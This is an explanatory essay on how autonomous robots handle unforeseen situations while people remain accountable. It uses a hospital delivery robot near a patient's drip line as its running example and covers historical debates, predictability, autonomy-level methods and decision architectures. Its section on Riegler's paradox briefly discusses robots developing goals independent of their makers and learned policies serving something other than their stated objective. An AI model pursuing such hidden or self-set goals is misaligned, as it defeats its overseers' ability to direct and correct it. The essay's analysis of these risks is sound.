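# Designing robots that act on their own in new situations while people stay accountable

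## How a programmed robot can meet a situation its makers never foresaw

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses what to do next and moves accordingly, without a person steering it. Examples already in use include self-driving cars, delivery robots and camera drones that follow their owners. People write and test the software before release, but events happen in streets, homes and hospitals that nobody foresaw. The robot should be able to cope with these events, and some person or organisation should still be able to explain what it did and answer for it.

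A hospital delivery robot is a wheeled cabinet that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It has a map of the building, a camera, a laser scanner at shin height, and software that plans a route around obstacles. Its makers listed the things they expected it to meet, such as parked beds, closed doors, wet floors and visitors who step in front of it. One night the robot turns a corner and comes to a patient lying on the floor. A drip line runs from the patient's arm across the corridor to a stand by the opposite wall. The laser beam passes above the line, so the robot's map shows a clear gap beside the patient, and the shortest route would take its wheels over the line. The robot could also stop, turn back or alert the nurses' station. Its makers never considered which of these it should do, because they hadn't thought of this case.

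A situation is novel here if the designers neither listed nor tested it and the training data (the recorded examples from which parts of the software learned) did not cover it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes such situations as inevitable for robots that work outside factories. Designers cannot specify every combination of tasks and constraints in advance, and human supervisors cannot stand by to resolve each one.

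### Autonomy and automation

Gammelli and colleagues define robot autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, especially from human operators. They distinguish it from the broader category of automation, which covers any technical means of reducing human work on a task. Engineers often automate best by simplifying the surroundings so that the machine has few decisions to make. A welding robot on a production line continually corrects its own motor commands without anyone prescribing each one, but engineers built the line around the robot, anticipated how conditions would vary and set the responses in advance. A delivery robot that follows a magnetic strip on the floor and stops at any obstruction is the same kind of automation.

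A second definition, from Müller's *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments* (2012), makes autonomy a relation between two agents. X is autonomous from Y to the degree that X pursues its goals without Y's input. This definition is useful because a robot can be more autonomous from one agent than from another. The strip-following robot can run all night without help from a nurse, so it is highly autonomous from its users, but it is hardly autonomous from its maker, who fixed its responses beforehand. Autonomy also varies with the ability in question. A robot may find its own way and still depend on the pharmacist to choose its load. A robot that works only in one mapped building is no less autonomous for that, because a building is not an agent.

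Some people reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that set their own goals. Müller replies that any system sets goals only within the limits of its design, and that goal-setting always has causes, in people as well as in machines. On this view, a system that can set its own goals has a further degree of autonomy and pursues higher-order goals. Calling the delivery robot autonomous therefore does not imply that it has free will.

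A single scale still hides differences. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of those it meant that no human operator was involved while the robot ran. The taxonomy adds five further forms:

- the robot's own goal-directed involvement
- control that robot and operator share
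- the degree to which nobody specified the behaviour before the robot started
- cognitive action, such as reasoning and making decisions
- physical action, such as freedom of movement

Only 18 papers used "autonomy" to mean behaviour that nobody had specified beforehand, the form most relevant to the patient in the corridor. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with two navigating robots. One receives a list of moves (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre), while the other is told only to reach a goal. They call this form "non-deterministic autonomy". The name is somewhat unfortunate, since they grant that the robot's programming still determines what it does in a given context. They also leave open how to measure it. Two possible measures are the number of "if" statements in the code and the variety of environments the robot may face.

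### Writing a procedure instead of a list of acts

A robot's programming can determine an act that its programmers did not choose. They would have chosen every act if the software were a look-up table, which Müller places at one extreme of the possible designs. One column of the table lists the states of the environment and the other gives the action for each. Such a table soon becomes too large for people to write, since twenty yes-or-no facts about a corridor (door open, floor wet, bed on the left) make more than a million combinations. It also has no row for tubing on the floor if that is not one of the twenty facts.

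Designers of autonomous robots write a procedure instead. Let *o* stand for the sensor readings at a given moment, together with whatever the robot has stored from earlier moments, and let *a* stand for the action that follows. The software is then a function π, and

*a* = π(*o*).

For the delivery robot, π might mark every cell of the map where the laser beam hits something, find the paths to the ward that avoid those cells, score each path for length and clearance, and choose the best. These steps produce an answer even for corridor layouts that nobody has ever drawn. The designers wrote π, but until the robot turned the corner, nobody had worked out the result for the particular *o* it met in the hospital corridor. There is no contradiction in saying that the makers programmed the robot but did not foresee what it would do, because the first claim is about π and the second is about *a*.

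The distance grows when π is a learned policy, a mapping from sensor readings to actions that is trained on data instead of written by hand as rules. The designers choose the data, the training method and the stated objective, which is the goal or reward they give the robot. This objective may differ from what they want. Training turns these choices into π, usually as a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

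In any case, a robot would often act too fast for a person to approve each action. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone whose planner produces a new motion plan about ten times a second, while the flight controller beneath it often runs at around 200 cycles a second, or 12,000 a minute.

A procedure that returns an answer for every input may still return bad answers. In the corridor, the planner works exactly as its designers intended, yet it steers the robot's wheels over the drip line.

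### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

People argued over this long before there were delivery robots. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything, but "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned her remark into a general objection that a machine can never do anything new, or never take its makers by surprise.

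Alan Turing (1950) answered the objection that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated what to expect of them or had calculated carelessly. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can likewise write a robot's policy π without working out every action *a* it will produce.

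Turing also doubted that anyone could write rules of conduct for people that covered every eventuality. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both lights show at once. Stopping seems safest, but it may cause another problem later. For example, a hospital robot with the rule "when in doubt, stop" could block a resuscitation team's way.

Turing's other argument concerned machines that learn. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly through signals that worked as rewards and punishments. He expected that the machine's teacher would often know little about what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In 1950 this was mostly a forecast.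 Turing had taught one simple machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

A much better example came by the end of the decade, when the American computer scientist Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but not how much weight each should have. After eight or ten hours of machine play, it could play better than he could.

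In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He used checkers programs of this kind as evidence. A learning program reviews its past games, searches for the weighting of features that best separates wins from losses, and then plays with the new weights. As a result, Wiener argued, its designer and operator lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. He allowed that people might eventually come to understand any machine, but he worried that their criticism of a fast one might arrive long after it could have helped, as when a driver reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

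Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, malfunctions aside, puts out nothing that has not been put in (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) held the same view two decades later, complaining in a draft review that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also recalled that Wiener in 1952 had attributed the danger of machines to human stupidity and shortcomings, a conclusion Samuel thought still valid.

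Samuel and Wiener hardly disagreed about the facts. Samuel had built a program that beat him, and Wiener never denied that people had built it. Samuel is right that a machine's acts come from choices people made. If the delivery robot crosses the drip line, "the robot decided" is an incomplete explanation, because people chose its route planner, the position of its sensor and the tests it went through. But Wiener is also right that having made those choices doesn't tell people in advance what the robot will do, and that an explanation found in its log the next morning comes too late to help the patient.

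Samuel's formula is too strong when it limits a program's output to what the programmer put in. Don Berkich, writing in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2018), compares that picture of programming to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. Real machines also take in information that no programmer supplied, like a toy car with an echo-locator and a disk that cuts its own notches in response to obstacles. The delivery robot, likewise, got the patient's position from its scanner. Berkich goes on to programs that evolve by mutation and selection, or that write further programs, and holds that in a real sense these have no programmer. That may be a fair description of how the code came about, but it settles less about accountability than it seems to, because somebody still decided to run the process, set the test that candidates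 had to pass, and put the winning program to use.

Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers. Samuel's checkers program could outplay him, but the rules he had given it allowed only legal moves on a checkerboard.

### Three kinds of predictability

Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a robot will do. They may predict exactly what it will do, what limits it will stay within, or how often it will fail. When Samuel sat down to play the program, he could not have named its next move, but he could be confident that the move would be legal. After enough games, he could also have estimated how often he would lose.

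Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. An observer could not predict the exact result, but knew it would be a sixteen-figure number and would arrive within two seconds.

The delivery robot's limits may be the only predictable thing about its behaviour. Suppose a simple device caps its speed at half a metre per second and cuts the motors when the bumper touches anything. Nobody can predict whether the robot will pass the patient, stop or turn back, but it will not go faster than a slow walk. That limit protects the patient from a hard collision, but it does little to protect the drip line, which even a slow wheel can drag out of an arm.

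People can predict exactly what the strip-following robot will do at an obstruction, because it always halts. How often halting does harm depends on how often somebody urgently needs the space where the robot has stopped, and the hospital may have no idea how often that happens.

A failure rate can be well known while the other two are not. Suppose staff have logged 20,000 deliveries and had to step in on 40 of them. They can expect about two failures in the next thousand, but they cannot tell which deliveries will fail. They also cannot tell from the count how bad a failure can get, since a late delivery and a torn-out drip line each count as one failure. The estimate holds only as long as the next thousand deliveries resemble the ones in the log. If none of the 20,000 involved a person on the floor, staff cannot use the rate to predict what will happen when one does.

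Müller accepts that greater autonomy means less control and less predictable behaviour. This is close to true by definition for a robot's exact acts, because the makers of a robot that needs no instruction for each case don't have to decide what it will do in each one. But greater autonomy doesn't necessarily make it harder to predict whether a robot will stay within a limit or how often it will fail. Designers can fix a limit separately from the software that picks the route, and a robot that handles more situations by itself may well fail less often than one that handles few.

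The answer also depends on who is predicting. An engineer with a copy of the software and a recording of the sensor readings may be able to replay what happened in the corridor and get the same act again, but the recording does not exist before the event. A nurse on the ward has neither the software nor the recording.

### Attribution, accountability, responsibility and liability

Four terms describe the human side of an unforeseen act, and everyday speech tends to use them interchangeably.

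An act is attributable when investigators can trace it to identifiable human choices in design, training, deployment or use. Suppose the robot's wheel catches the drip line and pulls it out. An engineer placed the scanner at shin height, a test manager left tubing off the list of obstacles, and a hospital administrator let the robot run at night when few staff were around. The act is attributable to those choices even though none of the three people foresaw the result. This part of Samuel's position still holds, but tracing an act to such choices depends on records. If nobody recorded who chose the scanner height or why, investigators cannot trace the act to that choice, even though someone made it.

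Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to explain what happened and to bear the consequences. It can fall on someone other than whoever made the decisive choice. The hospital may owe the patient an explanation even though the manufacturer chose where to put the scanner.

People are morally responsible for an outcome if they deserve blame or praise for it. On most accounts, this requires that they had some control over what happened and some chance of knowing that it might. If the engineer followed good practice and had no reason to think of tubing on a floor, blame would be unfair even though the engineer chose the height. Some philosophers argue that learning machines will cause harms for which no person can fairly be blamed, and call this a responsibility gap.

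Legal liability is an obligation that the law imposes, usually to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Its conditions differ between countries and kinds of claim. Sometimes it requires no fault, so a manufacturer may have to compensate the patient even if no one in the company did anything blameworthy.

Of the four, accountability is the easiest for an organisation to arrange ahead of time. The hospital can name the person who must explain the robot's actions, and give that person access to its logs, before anyone knows what the robot will do.

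## Deciding how much to leave to the robot

Long before a hospital names someone to answer for the delivery robot's actions, the designers have to settle which decisions the robot will make. To deal with the drip line in the corridor, they could have added tubing to their list of obstacles and written a response to it, asked the hospital for a service corridor that patients never enter, or had someone watch through the camera and approve each move. They could also have let the robot decide, and worked on making it decide well.

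Each approach has advantages. An inspector can read a list line by line and compare it with what the hospital wants. Simpler surroundings, such as a factory's welding cell, remove decisions altogether. A person knows at a glance what a tube in a patient's arm is for, and can explain afterwards why the robot went ahead. A robot that decides for itself doesn't need a signal or have to wait for approval. Most working robots combine these approaches, so designers mainly have to choose which to use for each part of the job.

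### Where lists run out

The look-up table for twenty yes-or-no features of a corridor has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. A team that tested one combination a minute, day and night, would need about two years. Ten more features would multiply that time by 1,024, to about 2,000 years.

With this many combinations, the team can't write a separate entry for each one, but it can write general rules that each cover many. "If a person is on the floor, stop two metres away" fixes one feature and leaves the other nineteen free, so it covers 524,288 combinations, half of the table. A rule that tests *k* of the twenty features covers 2²⁰⁻ᵏ combinations. The team would also have fewer cases to test if some features didn't affect every decision. If ten features affected only the robot's speed and the other ten only its route, there would be 2,048 cases, which would take less than a day and a half to test.

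Rules can conflict. Suppose another rule requires the robot to clear the way when a resuscitation team approaches. Both rules apply in 262,144 combinations, a quarter of the table, so somebody has to decide beforehand which takes priority. A rule, like a table, can also test only the features that its authors thought of.

Müller suggests giving a robot features, including physical ones, that make success more likely even in surroundings nobody has anticipated. A soft bumper, for example, reduces the harm from a collision with anything, including things its designers didn't foresee.

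### Why designers leave decisions to robots

People on Earth can't steer a Mars rover in real time because light takes up to 24 minutes to get there, according to Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026). If a driver saw a rock in a camera picture, the command to stop could reach the rover 48 minutes after the picture was taken. Human planners have instead sketched each of the Perseverance rover's routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover. During the drive, Perseverance's software scans up to 15 metres ahead and picks a path around rocks and sand. By December 2025, the rover had covered almost 40 kilometres, more than 90% of it by autonomous driving, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance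 Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

People still mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid. That same December the team let a generative AI model choose the waypoints too, for drives of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. They had time for this check because waypoints can be chosen before a drive, while the rover has to steer around rocks as it moves.

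On a road, a fraction of a second matters. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has remote staff who answer its cars' questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way signal delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about four metres while a picture goes out to staff in the United States and an answer comes back, or about seven metres if the staff are abroad, plus the distance it covers while the person thinks. Shneiderman (2020) points out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers leave no time for human intervention.

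Constant supervision is also expensive. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Assigning one person to watch each car would require 3,000 people on duty whenever the whole fleet was active. It is harder to say how much help the cars need. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the result of a 2026 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

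That inquiry also suggests that involving a person does not guarantee safety. The companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and driven past a school bus with its stop sign out.

In hospitals, designers cannot simplify the robot's surroundings. Diligent Robotics makes Moxi, a delivery robot that shares corridors and elevators with patients and staff. Moxi has worked in more than 25 hospitals and has made over 40,000 deliveries at one of them, Children's Hospital Los Angeles, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). The hospital credits it with saving more than 16,000 hours of staff time, or about 24 minutes a delivery. Diligent promises that hospitals need not alter their buildings for the new model. All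 safety and autonomy functions run on board, so the robot can finish a delivery where the Wi-Fi fails.

The number of deliveries doesn't show how many needed help from staff. But Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, admits that the first model often had to move cautiously because it worked among people. The company says the new model processes information about its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster and can therefore move less cautiously.

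### Müller's case for giving up control

Müller argues from cases like these that a robot must depend little on input from its maker or user to succeed in the real world. He defines intelligence as the ability to pursue one's goals successfully. A robot can do this by following a script where people have anticipated everything, but in the real world they can anticipate very little. He pictures a chart with the complexity of the task on one axis and that of the surroundings on the other. Factory robots do complex tasks in simple surroundings, while animals do simpler tasks in complex ones. Writing in 2012, he gave the example of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, where no robot of the time could deal with the inside of a reactor that nobody could describe in advance.

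The maker and user lose some control, but Müller thinks that easier interaction outweighs this loss. People already know how to deal with others by working out their goals, which they notice when someone's behaviour resists their own. Müller expects people to find this easier than technical control, and he urges designers to give up the wish to control such systems.

People lose control over each decision they hand to a robot, as Müller says, but they don't necessarily lose control of its work as a whole. Shneiderman blames a much-cited 1978 scale for making that wider loss seem inevitable. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so more automation looks like less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A modern camera, for example,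 sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the idea and adds that too much human control also carries risks.

A nurse who can redirect the delivery robot from a screen has less control over its steering but more over where the medicines go. That control is useful only if the nurse knows when to use it. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as a warning. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots had no training in overriding it.

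Müller offers no experiment to support his claim about interaction, but later work partly supports it. *Control Without Control* (2026) studied assistive robots that respond to people's natural behaviour without explicit commands, including a feeding robot that judges when someone is ready for the next bite. One user felt in control of the meal because the robot "stopped when I wanted to". Users felt less in control when a bite came too early or when they thought they had to hold unnaturally still. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a home robot that fetched and carried things. People felt most affinity with the autonomous version, less with one that mixed autonomy and remote control, and least with the purely remote-controlled one.

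Feeling affinity for a robot is very different from understanding it, though. A nurse who saw the delivery robot steer around the patient would probably assume it was also avoiding the drip, as a colleague would. The nurse would be wrong, because the drip line is not on the robot's map.

### Riegler's paradox

In *The paradox of autonomy*, Riegler is much less hopeful about interaction. Designers want a robot to find its own way to reach a goal they have set, as a robotic lawn mower works out how to cut the grass efficiently. Riegler calls this subgoal autonomy. But in complex surroundings, the original goal may become ill-defined or outdated, or turn out worse than some alternative. To cope with this, a robot would have to develop its own laws of behaviour, which he calls emerging autonomy. Its goals would then be independent of ours, and people could no longer simply instruct it. So as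 designers achieve more autonomy, the robot will serve the purpose they wanted it for less well.

Riegler argues that engineers judge a machine by its output, such as the length of the grass, whereas an animal acts to control its input, drinking until it no longer senses thirst. He also argues that an observer who sees only behaviour has little chance of working out the mechanism behind it. He calculates that a box with four inputs, four internal states and four outputs allows about four billion possible configurations. He borrows a further premise from the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that an instruction triggers changes in such a system without specifying what they will be.

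The argument is weakest where it moves from autonomy to independent goals. A system can control its input without choosing its own target. Riegler's own example of input control is a thermostat, which keeps the room at whatever temperature the householder sets. Maturana's premise would also imply that people can't take instructions. Hospital porters do take them, even though the changes an instruction triggers in a porter depend on the porter's brain.

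A robot that can find ways to reach a goal does not automatically start choosing its own goals. Perseverance has steered itself for most of its journey, but it does not choose where the mission goes. Under Müller's definition, a robot can be autonomous in one ability and dependent in another. Riegler bases his stronger conclusion on a prediction by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin that machines with independent goals will arrive whatever people do.

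His worry does apply to a robot whose designers let it revise its own goals and, in a milder form, to learned policies. Training may produce behaviour that serves something other than the stated objective, and many different inner mechanisms would pass the same tests.

Riegler looks to domesticated animals for a precedent. A horse was once an autonomous wild animal, and people now ride it from one place to another, so instruction may be possible after all. But he takes from the scientist Jared Diamond the figure that people managed to domesticate only 14 of 148 mammal species. The rest failed at least one of six conditions:

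- a cheap and easy food supply
- fast growth and short intervals between births
- willingness to breed in captivity
- a pleasant disposition
- little tendency to panic
- a social hierarchy that a human can enter and lead

Riegler suggests that robots might need counterparts to some of these, such as a way of choosing actions that doesn't turn random when something unexpected happens. He fears that machines, which share no ancestry with us, may meet none of the conditions.

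The low success rate of domestication is a poor guide to robots, because breeders had to start with animals whose drives evolution had already shaped, while a robot's makers choose its objective, body and off switch. The comparison fits learned policies better, since their designers also select for good behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it. Even so, an engineer can copy a policy, replay it and restore an earlier version, which breeders could not do with an animal. Riegler says cats don't count as domesticated, because they don't obey commands. But people have kept cats for thousands of years to catch mice, which cats do without orders. This example fits Müller's account better than the claim that there is a paradox.

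### What developers and users choose

People often give up some of a system's autonomy so that they can predict or direct it. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six worried about unpredictable behaviour. A development lead at a healthcare software firm had cut functions from the product, which reduced the number of unexplained results, and by then the firm could explain every faulty result it had found. Another respondent narrowed functions at the design stage, and a third used the system only in confined spaces. These are a few developers' accounts of their own work from seven years ago, and most of them were not building robots, but the accounts do show that removing a function was an ordinary engineering choice.

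Users' wishes are more varied. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 people a short video of a wheeled home robot with an arm and described four ways of running it. Participants rated how much control, predictability, responsibility and the like they would feel with each, on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, and its coefficients give these predictions:

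| How the robot runs | Acts autonomously? | Third party involved? | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | No | No | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| It follows the manufacturer's program | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | No | Yes | 1.4 |

A third party's involvement lowered the rating by about two points, and autonomy alone by about 0.9. Once a third party was involved, autonomy made almost no difference. If the user trusted the third party, the rating for the professionally steered robot rose to 2.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep a sense of control over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves.

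The taught robot's higher rating may partly reflect other differences between the descriptions, such as the option to override it. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, and that the fully autonomous one might start tasks without a command.

The researchers also analysed how participants ranked the four robots for six household tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants preferred the two autonomous robots. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, the robot they would steer themselves was most often their first choice. It led by a wide margin for fetching prescribed medicine and making a snack for a child with allergies, and the fully autonomous robot came last for both. The participants were all between 18 and 34, most were women, and they judged the robots from descriptions without having used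 them. Some doubted that they could steer a robot well, so the robot that feels most controllable may not be the safest.

Two more studies found that preferences vary by function. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people, mostly in Germany, rated how much autonomy an in-car assistant should have. For most functions, they wanted it to make suggestions or ask for approval. They allowed it more freedom with weather updates (an average level of 2.77) than with seat position (1.58), though individuals disagreed widely. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, but were happy for it to help unasked when their hands were full.

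### Choosing function by function

A single level of autonomy for the whole robot would ignore these differences. NASA engineers met the same problem when they planned flight software for a new crewed spacecraft. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, describe a procedure that designers of other robots can adapt:

1. Divide the system into functions, and label each as observing, interpreting, deciding or acting.
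2. Estimate the highest level of autonomy at which people would trust the function, on a scale from 1 (all human) to 8 (all computer).
3. Estimate the level at which the benefits best justify the costs.
4. Build the function to the lower of the two levels.
5. Repeat the exercise as tests, training or cheaper technology raise whichever limit is lower.

The estimates come from a questionnaire, and the version for deciding functions has 35 questions. Some ask how likely an unforeseen scenario is, whether a person could tell when to override the computer, and how much time there is to act. In a trial on the spacecraft, functions for the ascent scored as more autonomous than those for other phases of flight, because some ascent decisions must be made within milliseconds. Deciding functions scored as the least autonomous type.

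Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scores, so a 5 from the questionnaire did not reliably correspond to a 5 on the scale. They advised averaging the answers of several people with different backgrounds. People may also trust a function more than it deserves, and setting a low limit on paper does not prevent that. The method is still useful because it makes designers give a separate reason for each function.

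For the delivery robot, a team of designers and nurses might arrive at the following levels for four of its actions:

| Action | Trust limit | Cost–benefit limit | Level to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the motors when the bumper touches something | 8 | 8 | 8: automatic, with no human involvement |
| Steering around a parked bed | 6 | 7 | 6: automatic, but staff can see it and override it |
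| Passing a person on the floor | 3 | 6 | 3: only after a person approves |
| Loading the medicines | 4 | 1 | 1: a person does it |

The pharmacist could do the loading in seconds, so a robot arm would cost more than it saved. By contrast, letting the robot pass a person on the floor by itself would save staff a walk, but the nurses don't trust it to do so. At half a metre per second, the robot can stop well short of the patient and send a picture to the nurses' station, where someone can spot the drip line. This works only if the robot recognises a person on the floor and somebody is at the station at night to look at the picture.

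## Choosing how the robot makes its decisions

Whether the delivery robot recognises a person on the floor depends on how its software turns sensor readings into movement. Designers can write fixed rules, have the robot plan using a model of the world, build its behaviour from layers of simple reactions, train a policy on data, or start from a large pretrained model that converts camera images and instructions into movement. Gammelli and colleagues note that combining hand-designed and learned methods is often beneficial, but each method's weaknesses are easier to see when it is considered separately.

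### Fixed rules

A robot with fixed rules repeatedly reads its sensors, checks its rules in order of priority, and carries out the action of the first one that applies. Its designers set each rule's condition, action and priority in advance, so the robot's choice of rule depends only on its sensor readings. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripted routines or a remote operator.

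In a new situation, either no rule applies or the rule that applies was written for a different situation. Suppose the delivery robot has the rule "if there is an obstacle ahead, stop and wait". Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of visitors, who soon move on. The patient can't move, so the robot waits in the corridor until somebody happens to come by. Stopping keeps the drip line safe, but the robot does nothing to fetch help.

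### Planning over a model of the world

Gammelli and colleagues describe planning robots as repeating a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The software first turns raw camera and laser data into objects and distances. It combines these over time to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, takes new sensor readings, and starts the cycle again.

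In symbols, let *s* be the estimated state of the world. The designers supply a model *f* that predicts the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and a cost *c* for each step. The planner looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ with the lowest total cost,

*c*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *c*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

The plan itself does not exist until the robot has a particular state to plan from.

For the delivery robot, *c* would depend on length and clearance. Giving clearance more weight would not protect the drip line, because the line is missing from *s*, so *c* is the same for a route across it as for the same route over bare floor. Plans can also use outdated information. The textbook's drone updates its 3D map only about twice a second, so five motion plans in a row may use the same map.

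### A planner that surprised its makers

Engineers can read a planner's model and test its plans, but the planner may still surprise them. In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in charge of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft millions of miles from Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). Operators usually sent a spacecraft long lists of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine. A planner made a schedule, an executive program broke it into commands and checked that they took effect, and a diagnosis program identified which part had failed when something went wrong.

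*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, who built and tested Remote Agent, describes tests with about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting conditions, and with hundreds of likely equipment failures. Late in the work, the team found that the planner would fail to produce a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting moments, and they wrote a procedure for that case.

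The first surprise in flight came when the planner searched in a way the team had not seen in ground tests, though the plan it produced was correct. The team later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one used in the tests, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem. When the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running.

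Early the next morning, the ion engine was still firing when it should have stopped. The fault was in the executive, not the planner. The executive ran several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), and two of them were in a deadlock, meaning each had halted to wait for a signal from the other.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive two years earlier. It worked like this:

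1. A monitoring thread checks whether anything has changed since its last check.
2. It finds no change, so its next step is to wait for a signal.
3. Before the wait begins, something does change, and another thread sends the signal.
4. The signal has no effect, because the monitoring thread isn't waiting yet. The thread then starts to wait for a signal that has already gone.

The error causes harm only if the change happens in the tiny gap between the check and the wait. The fault that occurred in flight had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities and more than 300 hours of system tests, but in space it occurred in less than a day. The fix is to make the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other thread can interrupt.

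A model checker, a program that goes through every order in which the threads could act, could have caught the deadlock before the flight. In 1997, Havelund's team spent about 12 working weeks turning part of the executive into a simplified model, then ran a model checker on it and found five errors. However, the code that deadlocked in flight was outside the part they had modelled.

By late Tuesday afternoon, the Remote Agent team had found the cause of the deadlock, and they soon wrote a patch. The mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur during a short run. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour run overnight, and on Friday Remote Agent met its remaining objectives. During that run, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and Remote Agent correctly halted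 the engine's start-up.

The deadlock occurred despite the readable code, but that code let the team explain it quickly. They noticed the problem at about seven in the morning and had traced it to a specific omission by the end of the afternoon.

### Layered reactions

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed building robots without a central model of the world. His robots ran several layers of simple behaviour at once, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. The lowest layer moved the robot away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer kept working if the higher one failed. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

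The designers fix the reactions and decide which layer can override which. The robot's path results from how the layers interact with the surroundings, and isn't stored in the software beforehand. This lets the robot react quickly. If the patient moves an arm, the robot swerves without waiting for a new map or plan.

It also means that the software doesn't predict where a movement will lead. Layers may conflict, so that a robot moves back and forth between an obstacle and its destination. In the corridor, the lowest layer would steer the robot away from the patient and towards the open side, while a higher one kept it heading for the ward. The laser doesn't detect the drip line, so no layer reacts to it.

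### Policies learned from data

Designers who can't write down the right reactions may be able to demonstrate them. In imitation learning, people steer the robot while it records pairs of sensor readings *o* and actions *a*. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers, θ, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It maximises

the sum of log π_θ(*a* | *o*) over all recorded pairs.

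In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions, often in simulation, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely, so the choice of reward strongly affects what the robot learns to do. Either way, training sets the numbers θ, which the robot then uses in operation to compute an action from its current readings.

The formula rewards good answers only for readings in the data. For other readings, the policy still returns an action, often one that suited similar-looking examples. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tests ACT, a policy trained on demonstrations, on table-top tasks such as putting bread on a plate. ACT succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) under conditions like those in training and in 3 of 40 (8%) under unfamiliar ones. Both rates are low, and chance could explain the difference between them.

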